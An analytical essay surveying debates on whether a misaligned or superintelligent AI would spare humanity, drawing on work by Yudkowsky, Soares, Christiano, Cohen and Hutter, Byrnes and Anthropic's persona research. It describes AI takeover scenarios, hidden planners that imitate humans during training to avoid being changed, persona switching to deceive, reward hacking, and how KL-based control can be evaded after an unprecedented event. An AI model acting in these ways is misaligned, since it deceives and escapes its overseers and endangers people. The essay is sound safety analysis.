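Yudkowsky and Soares call the right kind of caring a narrow target. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a small preference for "free people getting what they want", and list seven ways it could go wrong. In one, the AI grants every wish, and humanity dies out because someone wishes for its destruction. Another is the nematode paradise. In a third, the AI digitises everyone, and the first people to master the simulation become its permanent dictators.

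People stay physically alive in the other four. The AI might isolate them and grant them limited wishes, which most use to ruin their minds or lives. It might build them a small world that satisfies their spite and vengefulness along with their better desires. It might steer their development towards something twisted, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are illustrations, and that they expect an AI never to start down this path.

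The supplement judges outcomes by whether the future would be wonderful. Its list is persuasive by that standard, but less persuasive about survival. People living under the values of the 2020s would have lost a great deal, but most people alive today already live under those values and find life tolerable. A wider range of AI values would therefore be humane than would meet the supplement's standard.

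The best reply is the further claim that an AI can hit this larger target without knowing much about human values. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that nobody would have to list and weight every human desire. In principle, an AI could have a goal that points at humanity and at whatever people are trying to do. They think current methods are much too crude for this, because the AI would still need the right notion of humanity and of what people are trying to do.

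A rough indication of what people want might be enough for an AI to leave them alive. The AI that repeats one perfect day forever does so because it does not value novelty. If it also stopped when people objected, it would not need to value novelty, because people would soon tell it they were bored. It could also learn that most people do not want to die without working out a theory of human good. One commenter argued that the wish to live is so simple and deep that almost any measure of what people want should pick it up.

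Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggested an even simpler starting point, not intervening at all. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give that system some computing power, and let it run. He thought preferences were the wrong language for pseudokindness, since an agent that thinks in terms of preferences looks for ways to improve things. He would instead have the AI respect a boundary and offer only help that does not manipulate the people inside. One weakness he saw is that a civilisation in a closed system can still destroy itself, as ours might by building AI.

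The reply also has a weakness. If the AI's goal is that nobody objects, it can fully achieve that goal by leaving people unable to object or by persuading them to agree. The people it changed in this way would again be substitutes for the existing ones. The AI has to care about the objections that existing people make while they are still themselves. That takes more than a vague warmth towards humanity but much less than a full understanding of human good, and most humans manage it with each other without settling any philosophical questions.

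Habryka's deeper worry is that concepts such as "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" may turn out to be confused once a mind understands the world much better. He compared them to the gods of an earlier age, whom people stopped trying to please without feeling any less kind. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it implausible that humans would end up wanting this for each other. On reflection, he might accept that his own resources could go to something better, but he would probably still want to keep alive anyone who preferred not to die. Human survival would require AIs to respect people's objections in the same way. Greenblatt expects many humans and many aliens to do so, but he gives no comparable argument about AIs.

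Soares has the stronger case on whether the future would be good for people, since an AI could respect every objection and still lead them, one agreed step at a time, to a life they would once have hated. Christiano has the stronger case on survival, because the narrow-target argument shows that a weak concern for something like people is not enough, but does not show that concern for actual people is rare.

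### Preferences that compete with kindness

An AI with one faint preference about humans may well have others. A commenter asked Christiano why an AI that gave a trillionth of its resources to protecting weak agents might not give another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering or arbitrary power over others, since those are human preferences too. The commenter thought that, for selfish reasons, he might prefer a misaligned AI that killed everyone to one that acted on all its desires. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in a footnote that an AI that simply picked up preferences from the concepts in human writing would care roughly as much about hell as about heaven.

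Christiano had set spite aside in his opening comment, and he agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He expects less spite in AIs than in humans because he sees no advantage in spite for an AI during training. The commenter suggested that spite might arise anyway if developers train AIs against each other to make them more competitive, or if they try to teach an AI a sense of justice, which could include a wish to punish.

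The model can take in a wish that people should die. Give it a weight s, so that the AI maximises

x + (e − s) · min(y/c, 1).

People now survive only if e − s is greater than c. When e and s are both much larger than c, the outcome depends mostly on which of the two is larger. If s is larger, the AI kills people even when sparing them would take no resources. A wish to see people suffer, by contrast, gives the AI another reason to keep them alive, because it can only satisfy that wish while they live, but it also makes their lives worse.

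A wish to improve people may be the bigger danger, because an AI can act on it and still keep them alive. Suppose the AI gives a weight of one billionth to people being alive and one trillionth to their being more agreeable. It cares a thousand times more about keeping them alive, and will readily accept the month's delay to do so. But edited people are still alive, so editing them satisfies both preferences, and the AI will do it if it takes few enough resources. A stronger wish to keep people alive wouldn't prevent this. They would be safe from editing only if the AI gave more weight to their objections than to making them agreeable.

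## Objectives that start as imitation and objectives that are engineered

Whether an AI cares about actual people depends partly on where its goals come from. A language model working as an agent writes out its reasoning and then writes a command that other software carries out. It therefore decides in a way that is a lot like talking, which it learned from people. A goal learned by imitating people is an imitation-derived objective. If an AI with such a goal avoids killing, it does so because the people who wrote its training text mostly talk and choose as if killing were wrong.

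An engineered objective comes from a reward or target that somebody specified. An example is the objective of a program that learned Go purely by playing against itself for a reward. Such an objective doesn't involve people unless the designer includes them.

### A strange and very clever human

Commenters on LessWrong have argued that an AI descended from language models might behave like a strange and very clever human. It would not reliably follow instructions and might lie, but it also might not turn the world into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. One commenter thought it would be aligned only in the way that odd individual people are, and expected this outcome only if some theoretical miracle made it the default.

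Another commenter was more hopeful and thought these AIs might take most of the cosmos for themselves but still spare humanity. The commenter thought they would decide this by talking, perhaps at enormous length, and saw no particular reason to expect their discussion to become alien. An AI can differ from humans psychologically in many ways and still weakly prefer not to destroy an existing civilisation.

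An obvious objection is that the underlying network works nothing like a brain. The hopeful commenter replied that an AI affects the world only through its behaviour, so if its abilities lie in its human-like talk, and that talk leads to decent decisions, it doesn't matter what produces the talk. The AI would not have to feel pity, as long as it acted as though it did.

A critic replied that this holds only in situations like those in training. Models that learned to sound human sometimes get stuck repeating one phrase, which no human writer would do. The hopeful commenter granted that good behaviour was a big assumption, and suggested that the AIs could write new training examples to cover unfamiliar situations. The AIs would then be responsible for their own alignment, and could mishandle it as badly as people might.

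"Human-like" also describes a wide range of characters. The same training text teaches a model to play tyrants, and the hopeful commenter also advised against bringing Voldemort to life.

### Would a good imitator let everyone die?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make the stronger claim that a very advanced system that learns only by imitating people would probably not take control of humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's extinction if they had that control. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, and training pushes imitators towards being indistinguishable from people.

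The part about taking control is weaker than the part about extinction. In a forum discussion of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, one commenter argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what a person would do with the ability. Another participant replied that most people stop wanting more at some point, and that someone given $10 million would not take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The first commenter expected at least one person in ten to take the $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

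But the same commenter was fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want humanity to go extinct. So the objection is mostly a reason to think takeover is more likely, and it doesn't weaken the argument for survival. An AI that imitates people might well seize power and then leave everyone alive.

People who would seize total power are unusual and may be more callous than most, a complication that neither side dwelt on. An AI that imitates humanity in general, but takes over only when it happens to be imitating someone ruthless, would act on worse values than the average in its training text.

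### Situations that nobody has recorded

No AI has ever taken over the world, so no training text records how real people behaved afterwards, and an imitator would have to guess. Cohen and Hutter themselves, working with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the best reason to worry about that guess.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human behaviour it has seen. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight it gives an explanation. One explanation is that people go on acting as they always have. Another is that they do so only until some unprecedented event, then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the second explanation is Δ bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ times the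 weight of the first, however much ordinary data it has seen.

A hypothesis that needs an extra 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An imitator without further training would almost never act on it. The hypothesis becomes dangerous when developers add reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever earns reward and can amplify a possibility the imitator did not rule out.

Developers commonly try to prevent this by penalising the trained system for straying from the imitator. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the imitator takes action a with probability p(a) and the trained system takes it with probability q(a), the divergence is

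KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)].

The trained system's divergence from the imitator becomes very large if the system often does something that the imitator almost never does. But being close to the imitator does not mean being close to the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but the imitator is unsure and gives the button a 1 percent chance. The person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that presses the button 1 percent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

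The same gap appears on a larger scale in the two explanations. Switching entirely to reward-seeking after the unprecedented event adds at most about Δ bits of divergence over the agent's lifetime, however long. Only a fairly tight limit on divergence would rule this out. Under a looser limit, the agent can wait for the event and then pursue reward without restraint, even if no human in the data would have behaved like that.

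Collecting more data helps very little. The simplest event that has not yet happened gets more complex over time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An AI takeover would be unprecedented and can be described in a few words.

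Real language models only roughly resemble this ideal imitator. When the researchers trained one with reinforcement learning, it did exploit the fact that the imitator rarely rules out simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one remedy, an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the human what to do. It soon needs to ask only rarely. The exact method takes too much computation to run, and it would protect people after a takeover only if the AI still asked them and followed their answers.

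Developers have another reason to go beyond imitation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) noted that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from being faster and more consistent, and predicted that other kinds of training would outperform imitation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also found no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it imitates. A system capable of taking over the world would therefore probably get some of its ability from other training, and Cohen and Hutter's argument would not fully apply to it. They regard reinforcement learners that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk.

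### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe what later training does to a model that starts as an imitator. The paper, published in February 2026, compares a language model to an author and the AI assistant to one of the author's characters. In pretraining, the model learns to portray a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional characters and AIs. Post-training, the paper's term for all later training, refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this account, people can predict how an AI assistant will behave largely by understanding the Assistant's personality and goals.

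The account also predicts that when training rewards a particular answer to a question, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This explains why models trained to put security holes into simple programs went on to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training was evidence that the Assistant is malicious. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not become broadly malicious, since writing it was then just following instructions.

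Researchers found a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of change and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. This is some evidence that training brought out a type of character the model had already learned.

If Marks and colleagues are right, a dangerous AI will probably have familiar faults such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. That supports the inheritance argument, because ambitious people usually don't want everyone dead. Resentment is more worrying. Christiano expected little spite in AIs because it gives no advantage in training, but a persona could inherit it from human characters who bear grudges. Marks and colleagues suggest that an Assistant that believes people have mistreated it might come to resent humanity, and they recommend treating it well for that reason, whether or not it is conscious.

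The Assistant is also an AI, and many fictional AIs are killers. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this goal. More likely, the model filled in what an AI with a secret goal usually wants in stories. They would like developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text.

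Cohen and Hutter discuss a related scenario from the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to believe that it is in the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story by taking over. They answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author would produce a plot rather than a working plan. This is a good answer for a pure imitator, but a poor one for a system that gets only its motive from the story and its abilities from other training.

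### Byrnes's case that engineered goals are ruthless

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks that fully engineered objectives will replace inherited ones and that the result will be lethal. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), about artificial superintelligence (ASI), he argues that random actions almost never found a company or create a new science, so there must be an explanation for how an AI that does such things finds the right actions. He knows of only two explanations that work in practice. The AI may imitate skilled humans, or it may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism.

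A search of this kind uses whatever works. If its goal is to make a person happy, it will look for the most reliable way to do that, which may be to drug them. If it is penalised for lying, it learns not to get caught. Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models became dominant know from experience that the systems are ruthless unless programmers make a deliberate effort to prevent it.

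Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that such an AI would not pick up kindness just by watching people. He gives the example of Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns what Ahmed wants and that people who queue get ice cream. It doesn't come to want Ahmed to have ice cream, and it wants to queue only as a way to get ice cream. In pretraining, by contrast, when the next word in a document is "sorry", training directly makes the model more likely to write "sorry" in that context, whether or not it has any reason to apologise. Byrnes thinks the model picks up human-like desires and habits along with the behaviour.

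A reinforcement learner gets its desires from its reward function, which programmers write in code. Nobody knows how to write code that makes an AI value people for their own sake. Byrnes has made this problem a major part of his research and does not think it is impossible. In his view, people also learn by reward, and most are not ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts. An engineered objective could therefore be humane if someone found the right reward function. Without one, people would have to hope that very different minds come to share some of their values.

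Byrnes expects imitation to give way to methods that produce ruthless AI, whether or not developers keep using language models. He thinks language models that get their abilities mainly from imitation will never go far enough beyond human knowledge to become superintelligent, so developers will turn to another design that can. If developers do find a way to make language models superintelligent, he thinks they will have done it by adding consequentialism.

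He defends the second half with a thought experiment about a sealed box, in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a virtual world with no new human data. To build up new sciences as humanity has done, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they keep whatever seems right, errors accumulate. So they must keep ideas according to what those ideas achieve, and over the centuries this selection outweighs whatever they learned in pretraining.

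A commenter reasonably replied that humans in the box would also keep ideas because they worked, but would not have to become ruthless, because their social instincts would still guide them. If language models have acquired something similar by imitation, it might guide their learning too. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate the general process by which Joe learns. Even if language models can't do this, that does not show that they would turn ruthless if they could. Still, even the commenter expected developers to produce ruthless systems by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

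### What reinforcement learning does to an imitator

Today's assistants mix imitated and engineered objectives. Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of reinforcement learning that come after pretraining. One rewards answers that human or AI judges like, and the other rewards success that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a math problem.

He attributes 99 percent of current models' competence to imitation, and illustrates this with guesses about a model's chance of writing a hard proof correctly. An untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance. Pretraining raises it to 0.1 percent, judges' ratings to 1 percent, and checkable rewards to 30 percent. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten gained, or 95 percent, which is less than he claims but still most of the improvement. He says the claim may fail as reinforcement learning grows.

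Reinforcement learning can greatly affect which character the model plays even if it does only a small share of the work. In the proof example, it raises the chance of success 300-fold. If it did the same for a ruthless character that the pretrained model plays one time in a thousand, the trained model would play that character 30 percent of the time.

The mathematics of the KL penalty makes this more precise. If training maximises the average reward minus λ times the divergence, the best solution is a standard one:

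q(a) ∝ p(a) exp(r(a)/λ),

where r(a) is the reward for behaviour a. It follows that the odds between two behaviours change only if their rewards differ. A behaviour that earns 7λ more than another becomes about 1,100 times more likely relative to it.

Byrnes's account of the history of language models fits this formula. He sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would end in betrayal if the chance arose, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Lasting niceness is much more common than the treacherous kind because internet text comes from people, whose kindness is usually sincere. Judges mark down the grumpy behaviour, so it becomes rarer. They cannot tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so both earn the same reward and the ratio between them stays the same as after pretraining. Training on checkable rewards can change the ratio because it reinforces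 whatever succeeds, which sometimes includes lying or cheating. Byrnes expects developers to fix many of the faulty tasks that reward cheating, but doubts they can remove the problem completely.

The formula also suggests that a slight concern for people could survive a lot of reinforcement learning. Proving theorems and fixing software seldom require an AI to choose between people's lives and its score. If caring about people doesn't lower the AI's reward, it stays as likely as it was before reinforcement learning, which agrees with Christiano's argument that training would barely change a very weak drive.

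This depends on whether training can change one trait without changing others. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that occur together in the pretraining data. If training selects whole bundles, then rewarding an AI for cheating on its tests may also make it callous, even if no test rewarded callousness, because people who cheat are more often callous. Similarly, rewarding honest and helpful work may strengthen a concern for human life that the training never tested. So whether an AI spares humans after a takeover could depend on how carefully developers wrote its programming exercises to avoid rewarding cheating.

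### Two ways the inheritance could fail

Developers could train a model until little of its imitation of humans is left. Marks and colleagues expect this risk to increase with more post-training, especially if AIs learn to do things that no human character does, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of scattered factories directly. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and they did not notice their account becoming less accurate. They call this an intuitive judgement, though, and think it could change.

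The change need not make any persona less human. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives people although neither character lies. A system could similarly choose which persona to play in order to pursue a goal that none of them has. Such an AI might talk humanely throughout a takeover without acting humanely. Marks and colleagues think such a switching mechanism would probably be crude, with a goal that people could predict from its training.

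The other possibility is that the model was alien from the start. People who suspect this often picture the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly persona as a mask that it may one day take off. Yudkowsky has argued that a model able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan, and the worry is that it could use this ability to pursue goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner inside a predictor is used to work out what a person would do next, and that nobody has shown why anything in the system would carry out a plan of its own.

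They also consider a hidden planner that imitates people during training only to avoid being changed, and pursues its own aims later. To pass as human, the system would need another part that works out what people would do, and the planner would only have to approve that part's answers during training. Since even a rock could do that, they argue, training should gradually turn the planner into something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It also applies only to imitation. Once reinforcement learning begins to reward planning, a planner improves performance, so training tends to preserve it. An alien planner is therefore more likely to develop late in training than to be there from the start.

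The little direct evidence available fits this. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant solving a simple probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to work out how to do the most harm by poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't speaking as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model it came from usually gave both outcomes about the same probability, showing no sign of a hidden preference, alien or otherwise. The preference appeared only after post-training, and it matched the Assistant's.

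## The generic values hypothesis

If Byrnes is right, people who face an AI with an engineered objective can only hope that a very different mind comes to share some of their values. The generic values hypothesis is the conjecture that the values a mind reaches on reflection, after examining and revising its initial values, depend little on the details of the mind, so AIs and humans would come to share many of them.

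The conjecture comes in three strengths, which have different consequences for survival.

| Version | What it claims | What it would mean for people |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | All sufficiently capable minds reach similar values | They might survive any AI, however developers trained it |
| Cultural | Minds that start from human culture reach similar values | They might survive an AI descended from a language model, but not one with an engineered objective |
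| Autonomy | Minds differ in most of their values but respect the autonomy of those who already exist | They would survive, probably with a small share of the resources |

Only the autonomy version directly implies that people survive. The universal version could be true and everyone could still die if all minds, including human ones, would on reflection prefer a universe of blissful simulations to one that contains the present population. Minds can also fight because they share a value, as when two princes both want the throne. An AI that shared only the human wish to control one's own future would compete with humans, so the shared values have to include some concern for others.

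Reflection may take an AI a long time, and killing people is most useful to it early on, while it is still fighting for control. An AI that would have come to value humanity after a thousand years of thought could kill everyone in its first month. Convergence protects people only if it happens quickly, or if the AI expects its values to change and avoids doing anything irreversible in the meantime.

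### Do all capable minds agree in the end?

One LessWrong commenter argued directly for the universal version. If people really want certain values, the commenter reasoned, there are probably strong "proofs" that those values are good, or that agents tend to acquire them, even if nobody has found them yet. A superintelligence would presumably find them. A critic replied that human values look like an accidental product of evolution acting on particular populations in a particular environment. By analogy, the critic likes vanilla ice cream but does not infer that all advanced aliens will come to like it.

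The critic's argument is stronger. Mathematicians accept a theorem because it follows from axioms they already accept. A proof that people's lives matter would likewise need a premise about what matters, and an AI that cares only about something else could understand the proof and still reject the premise. The universal version of the hypothesis requires values that would motivate any mind, whatever it cared about before, and nobody has produced an example.

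The hypothesis also requires humans to converge with each other. Habryka thinks the idea of kindness stops being coherent under long reflection, and he would not be very surprised to end up disagreeing even with other humans about what it means. Nobody can test this, but if people with nearly identical brains would disagree, there is little reason to expect agreement from minds that differ far more.

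Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* is the best-known argument that getting an AI's values almost right would not be good enough. It claims that human value has many separate parts, several of which are so important that losing just one would make the future worthless. In Yudkowsky's view, most possible goals would produce futures that even someone who welcomes strange minds and likes variety would find sterile and boring.

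Fragility defeats the hope that an AI's values need only resemble ours for it to build a good future. It isn't an objection to exact convergence, since no small differences in values would remain. It is also a much weaker objection to the autonomy version. People who keep some resources and their independence also keep their own sense of humour and dislike of monotony, so the AI doesn't need either.

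### What competition produces

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the most developed case that human-like values could arise again, in a talk at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He was answering a fear the blogger Scott Alexander described in *Meditations on Moloch*, that when many agents compete hard enough, those that spend anything on love or beauty lose to those that spend everything on growth, until no other values are left. Millidge pointed out that this kind of competition already exists in nature and has produced enormous variety. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. The more common a species becomes, the more its rivals gain by evolving to counter it, which reduces its advantage.

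Millidge thinks human values came from the same process. A group that cooperates usually beats individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured drives that support cooperation. Affection keeps allies together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy works against large gaps in power. Many animals have similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Societies turned these drives into ideas such as charity, duty and justice, which they teach to each generation. Millidge suggests a world of trillions of competing AIs might develop something similar.

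He attaches conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with one another, and remember who cheated. A standard result in game theory shows why. Suppose two agents deal with each other repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability d that they will meet again. An agent that cooperates earns R per round. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount T once, then P in every later round, because its partner stops cooperating. Cooperating is worth R/(1 − d) in total and cheating is worth T + dP/(1 − d), so cooperation pays when

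d > (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the agents should cooperate if they are more likely than not to meet again. These payoffs might describe two AIs of similar strength, since each would lose a lot from lasting hostility. P measures how well an agent does once cooperation has ended. But an AI that stopped cooperating with people who could not fight back might take their land and power stations. If that raises P to 4, d would have to be greater than 2 for the AI to cooperate, which is impossible for a probability. The AI then does better by cheating, however long the relationship could have lasted.

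Millidge accepts that the argument fails for a single all-powerful AI. But he stresses that being stronger than any other agent is different from being stronger than all the others combined, since a coalition could still defeat an AI that is only the strongest. This helps humans if some coalition has a reason to include them, which several commenters on the talk doubted. One expected humans to be dead in these worlds, and all the interesting cooperation to happen after the weaker players had lost. Another compared the AIs to corporations, which have reputations and make agreements. This commenter saw that as useful but argued that nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake, and that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

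AIs may also be able to cooperate without values like ours. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and win trust, and so have more children, but that other traits and methods could bring the same benefits. An agent could build up a record of honesty, make its thinking easy for others to inspect, or immediately merge with potential allies. Millidge similarly notes that AIs may be able to read each other's minds or combine into one, which would leave many human values without a purpose. He adds that people follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. An AI with enough computing power could work this out each time.

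Although Millidge and Soares reach different conclusions, both can expect AIs to cooperate with each other, and neither has shown that AIs would do so out of affection. One commenter on Millidge's talk thought the motive was crucial, since people quickly drop habits they adopted only because they were useful. Children, for example, stop asking their parents for lifts when they grow up. The commenter argued that an AI that is friendly only because friendliness is useful will betray its friends when it notices that friendliness is no longer useful, and that real friendship means caring about the friend for the friend's own sake.

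A reply that appears to be Millidge's concedes most of this. It says cooperation may be a large attractor, meaning an outcome that many different starting points lead to, but grants that the cooperation needn't involve humans or match the values we consider good. The argument therefore gives little support to the universal version and none to the autonomy version, which is about how the strong treat those who cannot retaliate.

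### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Another argument starts from what minds learn rather than what they compete over. The forum post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* defines the natural abstractions hypothesis as the claim that a wide class of systems will, just by observing the world, form concepts similar to the ones humans form. For example, even a superintelligence would find the concept "tree" useful, because the world contains many trees and knowing that something is a tree helps to predict many other things about it.

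John Wentworth, the alignment researcher most associated with the idea, makes the narrower claim that the things people value are natural abstractions. For example, people care about their children and about forests, and a very different mind would probably have concepts for both. He is agnostic about whether "human values" as a whole is a natural abstraction.

There are good reasons to expect an AI to have some such concept. People constantly talk about what they want and what they think they ought to want, and this talk affects what they do. An AI will therefore predict people better if it can represent the values they are trying to express. One commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is much easier for someone who knows the right answer.

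Yudkowsky expects the overlap to be uneven. In a 2024 discussion with Wentworth, he said it would not surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expected larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind's own workings. The concept "easy to understand", for example, depends on what counts as effort for the mind in question, and an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. He thinks human values are heavily reflective in this way, since many of them concern how people feel or whether they control their own lives. By contrast, a robot that wants to minimise the amount of blue in the universe has a goal that doesn't involve anyone's inner states.

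Others in the discussion replied that an AI could learn human concepts without having human inner workings. A person could study an intelligent alien species and come to predict what it found easy or considered ethical without feeling the same way. Another participant pointed out that an AI unable to understand what people want would also fail to understand their science, since it learns about both from the same books. It would have to discover physics for itself, and it could hardly manipulate people it didn't understand. This is a strong reply, so an AI able to take over the world by using human knowledge probably shares many human concepts.

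An AI that understands human values would not necessarily act on them. A good actor can play a serial killer without feeling any urge to kill, and a swindler needs to understand trust at least as well as an honest person does. Similarly, an AI could represent human values in fine detail and use that knowledge only to predict or deceive people. Natural abstractions alone are therefore not evidence for any version of the hypothesis.

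Goertzel, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses an argument that tries to bridge this gap. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise human happiness, and it concludes that it should put everyone on a dopamine drip. It would have to ignore a huge amount of information about what the person meant. According to the argument, an AI that careless would have failed many earlier tests and would never have become dangerous. This gives a reason to expect fewer stupid misreadings, but an AI can interpret an instruction correctly and still pursue a different goal.

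Shared concepts matter more when training gives an AI its goals. A learner taught by pointing at power outlets will probably pick up "power outlet", not "place one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", because outlets are the more natural category. If "what this person wants" is a similarly natural category, then rewarding an AI for helping people might well give it that goal. But "what the person giving the rewards will approve of" is also a natural category, and it fits the rewards even better, because the rewards also reflect that person's mistakes. So natural concepts make it more likely, but not certain, that training gives an AI real concern for people.

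### Copying kindness instead of evolving it

In the rest of his essay, Soares argues that many accidents went into human kindness. Even minds that solve the problem of trust by adopting some of their partners' goals can differ in how fully they adopt those goals, how long they stay patient, and how they guard against fakers. Soares expects a very different mind to settle these details differently and end up with something people wouldn't recognise as niceness. Power corrupts humans, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way that nobody thought to guard against.

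Soares also thinks that empathy may depend on a quirk of the brain. People plausibly understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, because other people are similar to them. When they imagine someone else in pain, the thought is in a form that can trigger their own pain. In an AI, several unrelated parts might serve the functions that pain serves in us, and its model of a human might have nothing in common with its model of itself. The same training that produces empathy in a child could then produce something entirely different in an AI. Soares compares someone who expects AIs to develop empathy, having only seen human minds, to someone who has only seen biology and so expects every powerful machine to be edible.

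As evidence for his opponents' view, Soares himself notes that sociopaths have not taken over the human population. People are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so real caring has been an advantage. But this shows that caring helps among humans, who judge each other with human instincts over a lifetime of interactions. An AI that could fake concern perfectly, or no longer needed anyone's trust, would not face the same pressure to care.

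These arguments seriously weaken the universal version, because they remove the main reason to expect an unrelated mind to develop kindness on its own. They have much less force against the cultural version, because a language model doesn't have to repeat the evolution of human kindness. It learns from text written by people who already have that kindness, and the accidents that Soares lists have shaped the text throughout. There is still the old question of whether a model that imitates this text learns to care about people or only to sound as if it does, but we can't answer it by showing that human kindness depended on accidents.

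Matthew Barnett, in his *Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws an optimistic conclusion from this kind of inheritance. He expects AIs to think much as we do in many relevant respects, despite their quite different neural structure. He would be happy to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values. But children also inherit the instincts through which their parents learned to care. One commenter suggested that an anthropologist who understood the innate human reward system 100,000 years ago could have predicted that people today would feel empathy for their own group, love their children and want revenge. If innate rewards have kept human values that stable across cultural changes, culture may have less influence than the cultural version requires, and an AI with different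 rewards could develop values far from those of the people it learned from.

A mind could also take the contingency of kindness as a reason to abandon it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how evolutionary debunking arguments, which challenge values by pointing to their evolutionary origins, bear on AI alignment. People who learn that kindness evolved because it helped people to have children usually go on being kind, but an AI that learned this about the kindness it got from humans might not.

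### Respect for others as a natural target

The autonomy version needs an AI to share only one trait with us, which is responding directly to the preferences of whoever it is dealing with. Carlsmith describes this as a key feature of niceness in *Being nicer than Clippy*. If some aliens don't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them, whatever else one thinks of them. An AI with this trait can take its guidance from people, so the arguments about fragile and accidental values affect the autonomy version least.

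One participant in the forum debates also claimed that this kind of respect is a natural target for AI values, because giving weaker agents resources and leaving them to develop in their own way is a meaningful idea in itself, like "tree". On this view, accidents of training would mostly affect how much weight an AI gave the idea, and would do little to distort it. Even AIs that mostly didn't care could then support enclaves of humanity's descendants. The participant said the dispute depends on whether AI values really tend toward this idea, and thought they might, largely because AIs begin by learning from human data. The claim is therefore more about minds from human culture than about all possible minds.

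A critic answered that someone can devote one millionth of their concern to a flower and still pave over it if they want a parking space there more. But that is far more concern than an AI would need to accept a month's delay to spare humans, so the comparison applies mainly to a struggle for control.

The same critic also worried that a faint desire for justice could lead an AI to punish people. The defender of the attractor replied that such hells could exist alongside the enclaves without replacing them. That reply addresses whether people would survive, but those in the hells would still suffer. The defender also thought the case for punishment as a natural target was weaker, because punishment requires an AI to care about people in a distorted way, somewhere between ignoring them and caring about them properly. The defender saw less reason to expect minds to settle there. Soares's argument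 suggests that they might settle almost anywhere, since he thinks the details of caring can vary in so many ways.

Developers might not need every mind to converge on the same values. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* describes two conditions that would be enough for full alignment. Some process would have to carry an AI from anywhere in a region of possible goals towards goals that people would agree with on informed reflection, and that region would have to be broad enough for developers to be very confident of hitting it at the first attempt. For humans merely to survive, the AI's final goals should not have to match those goals as closely.

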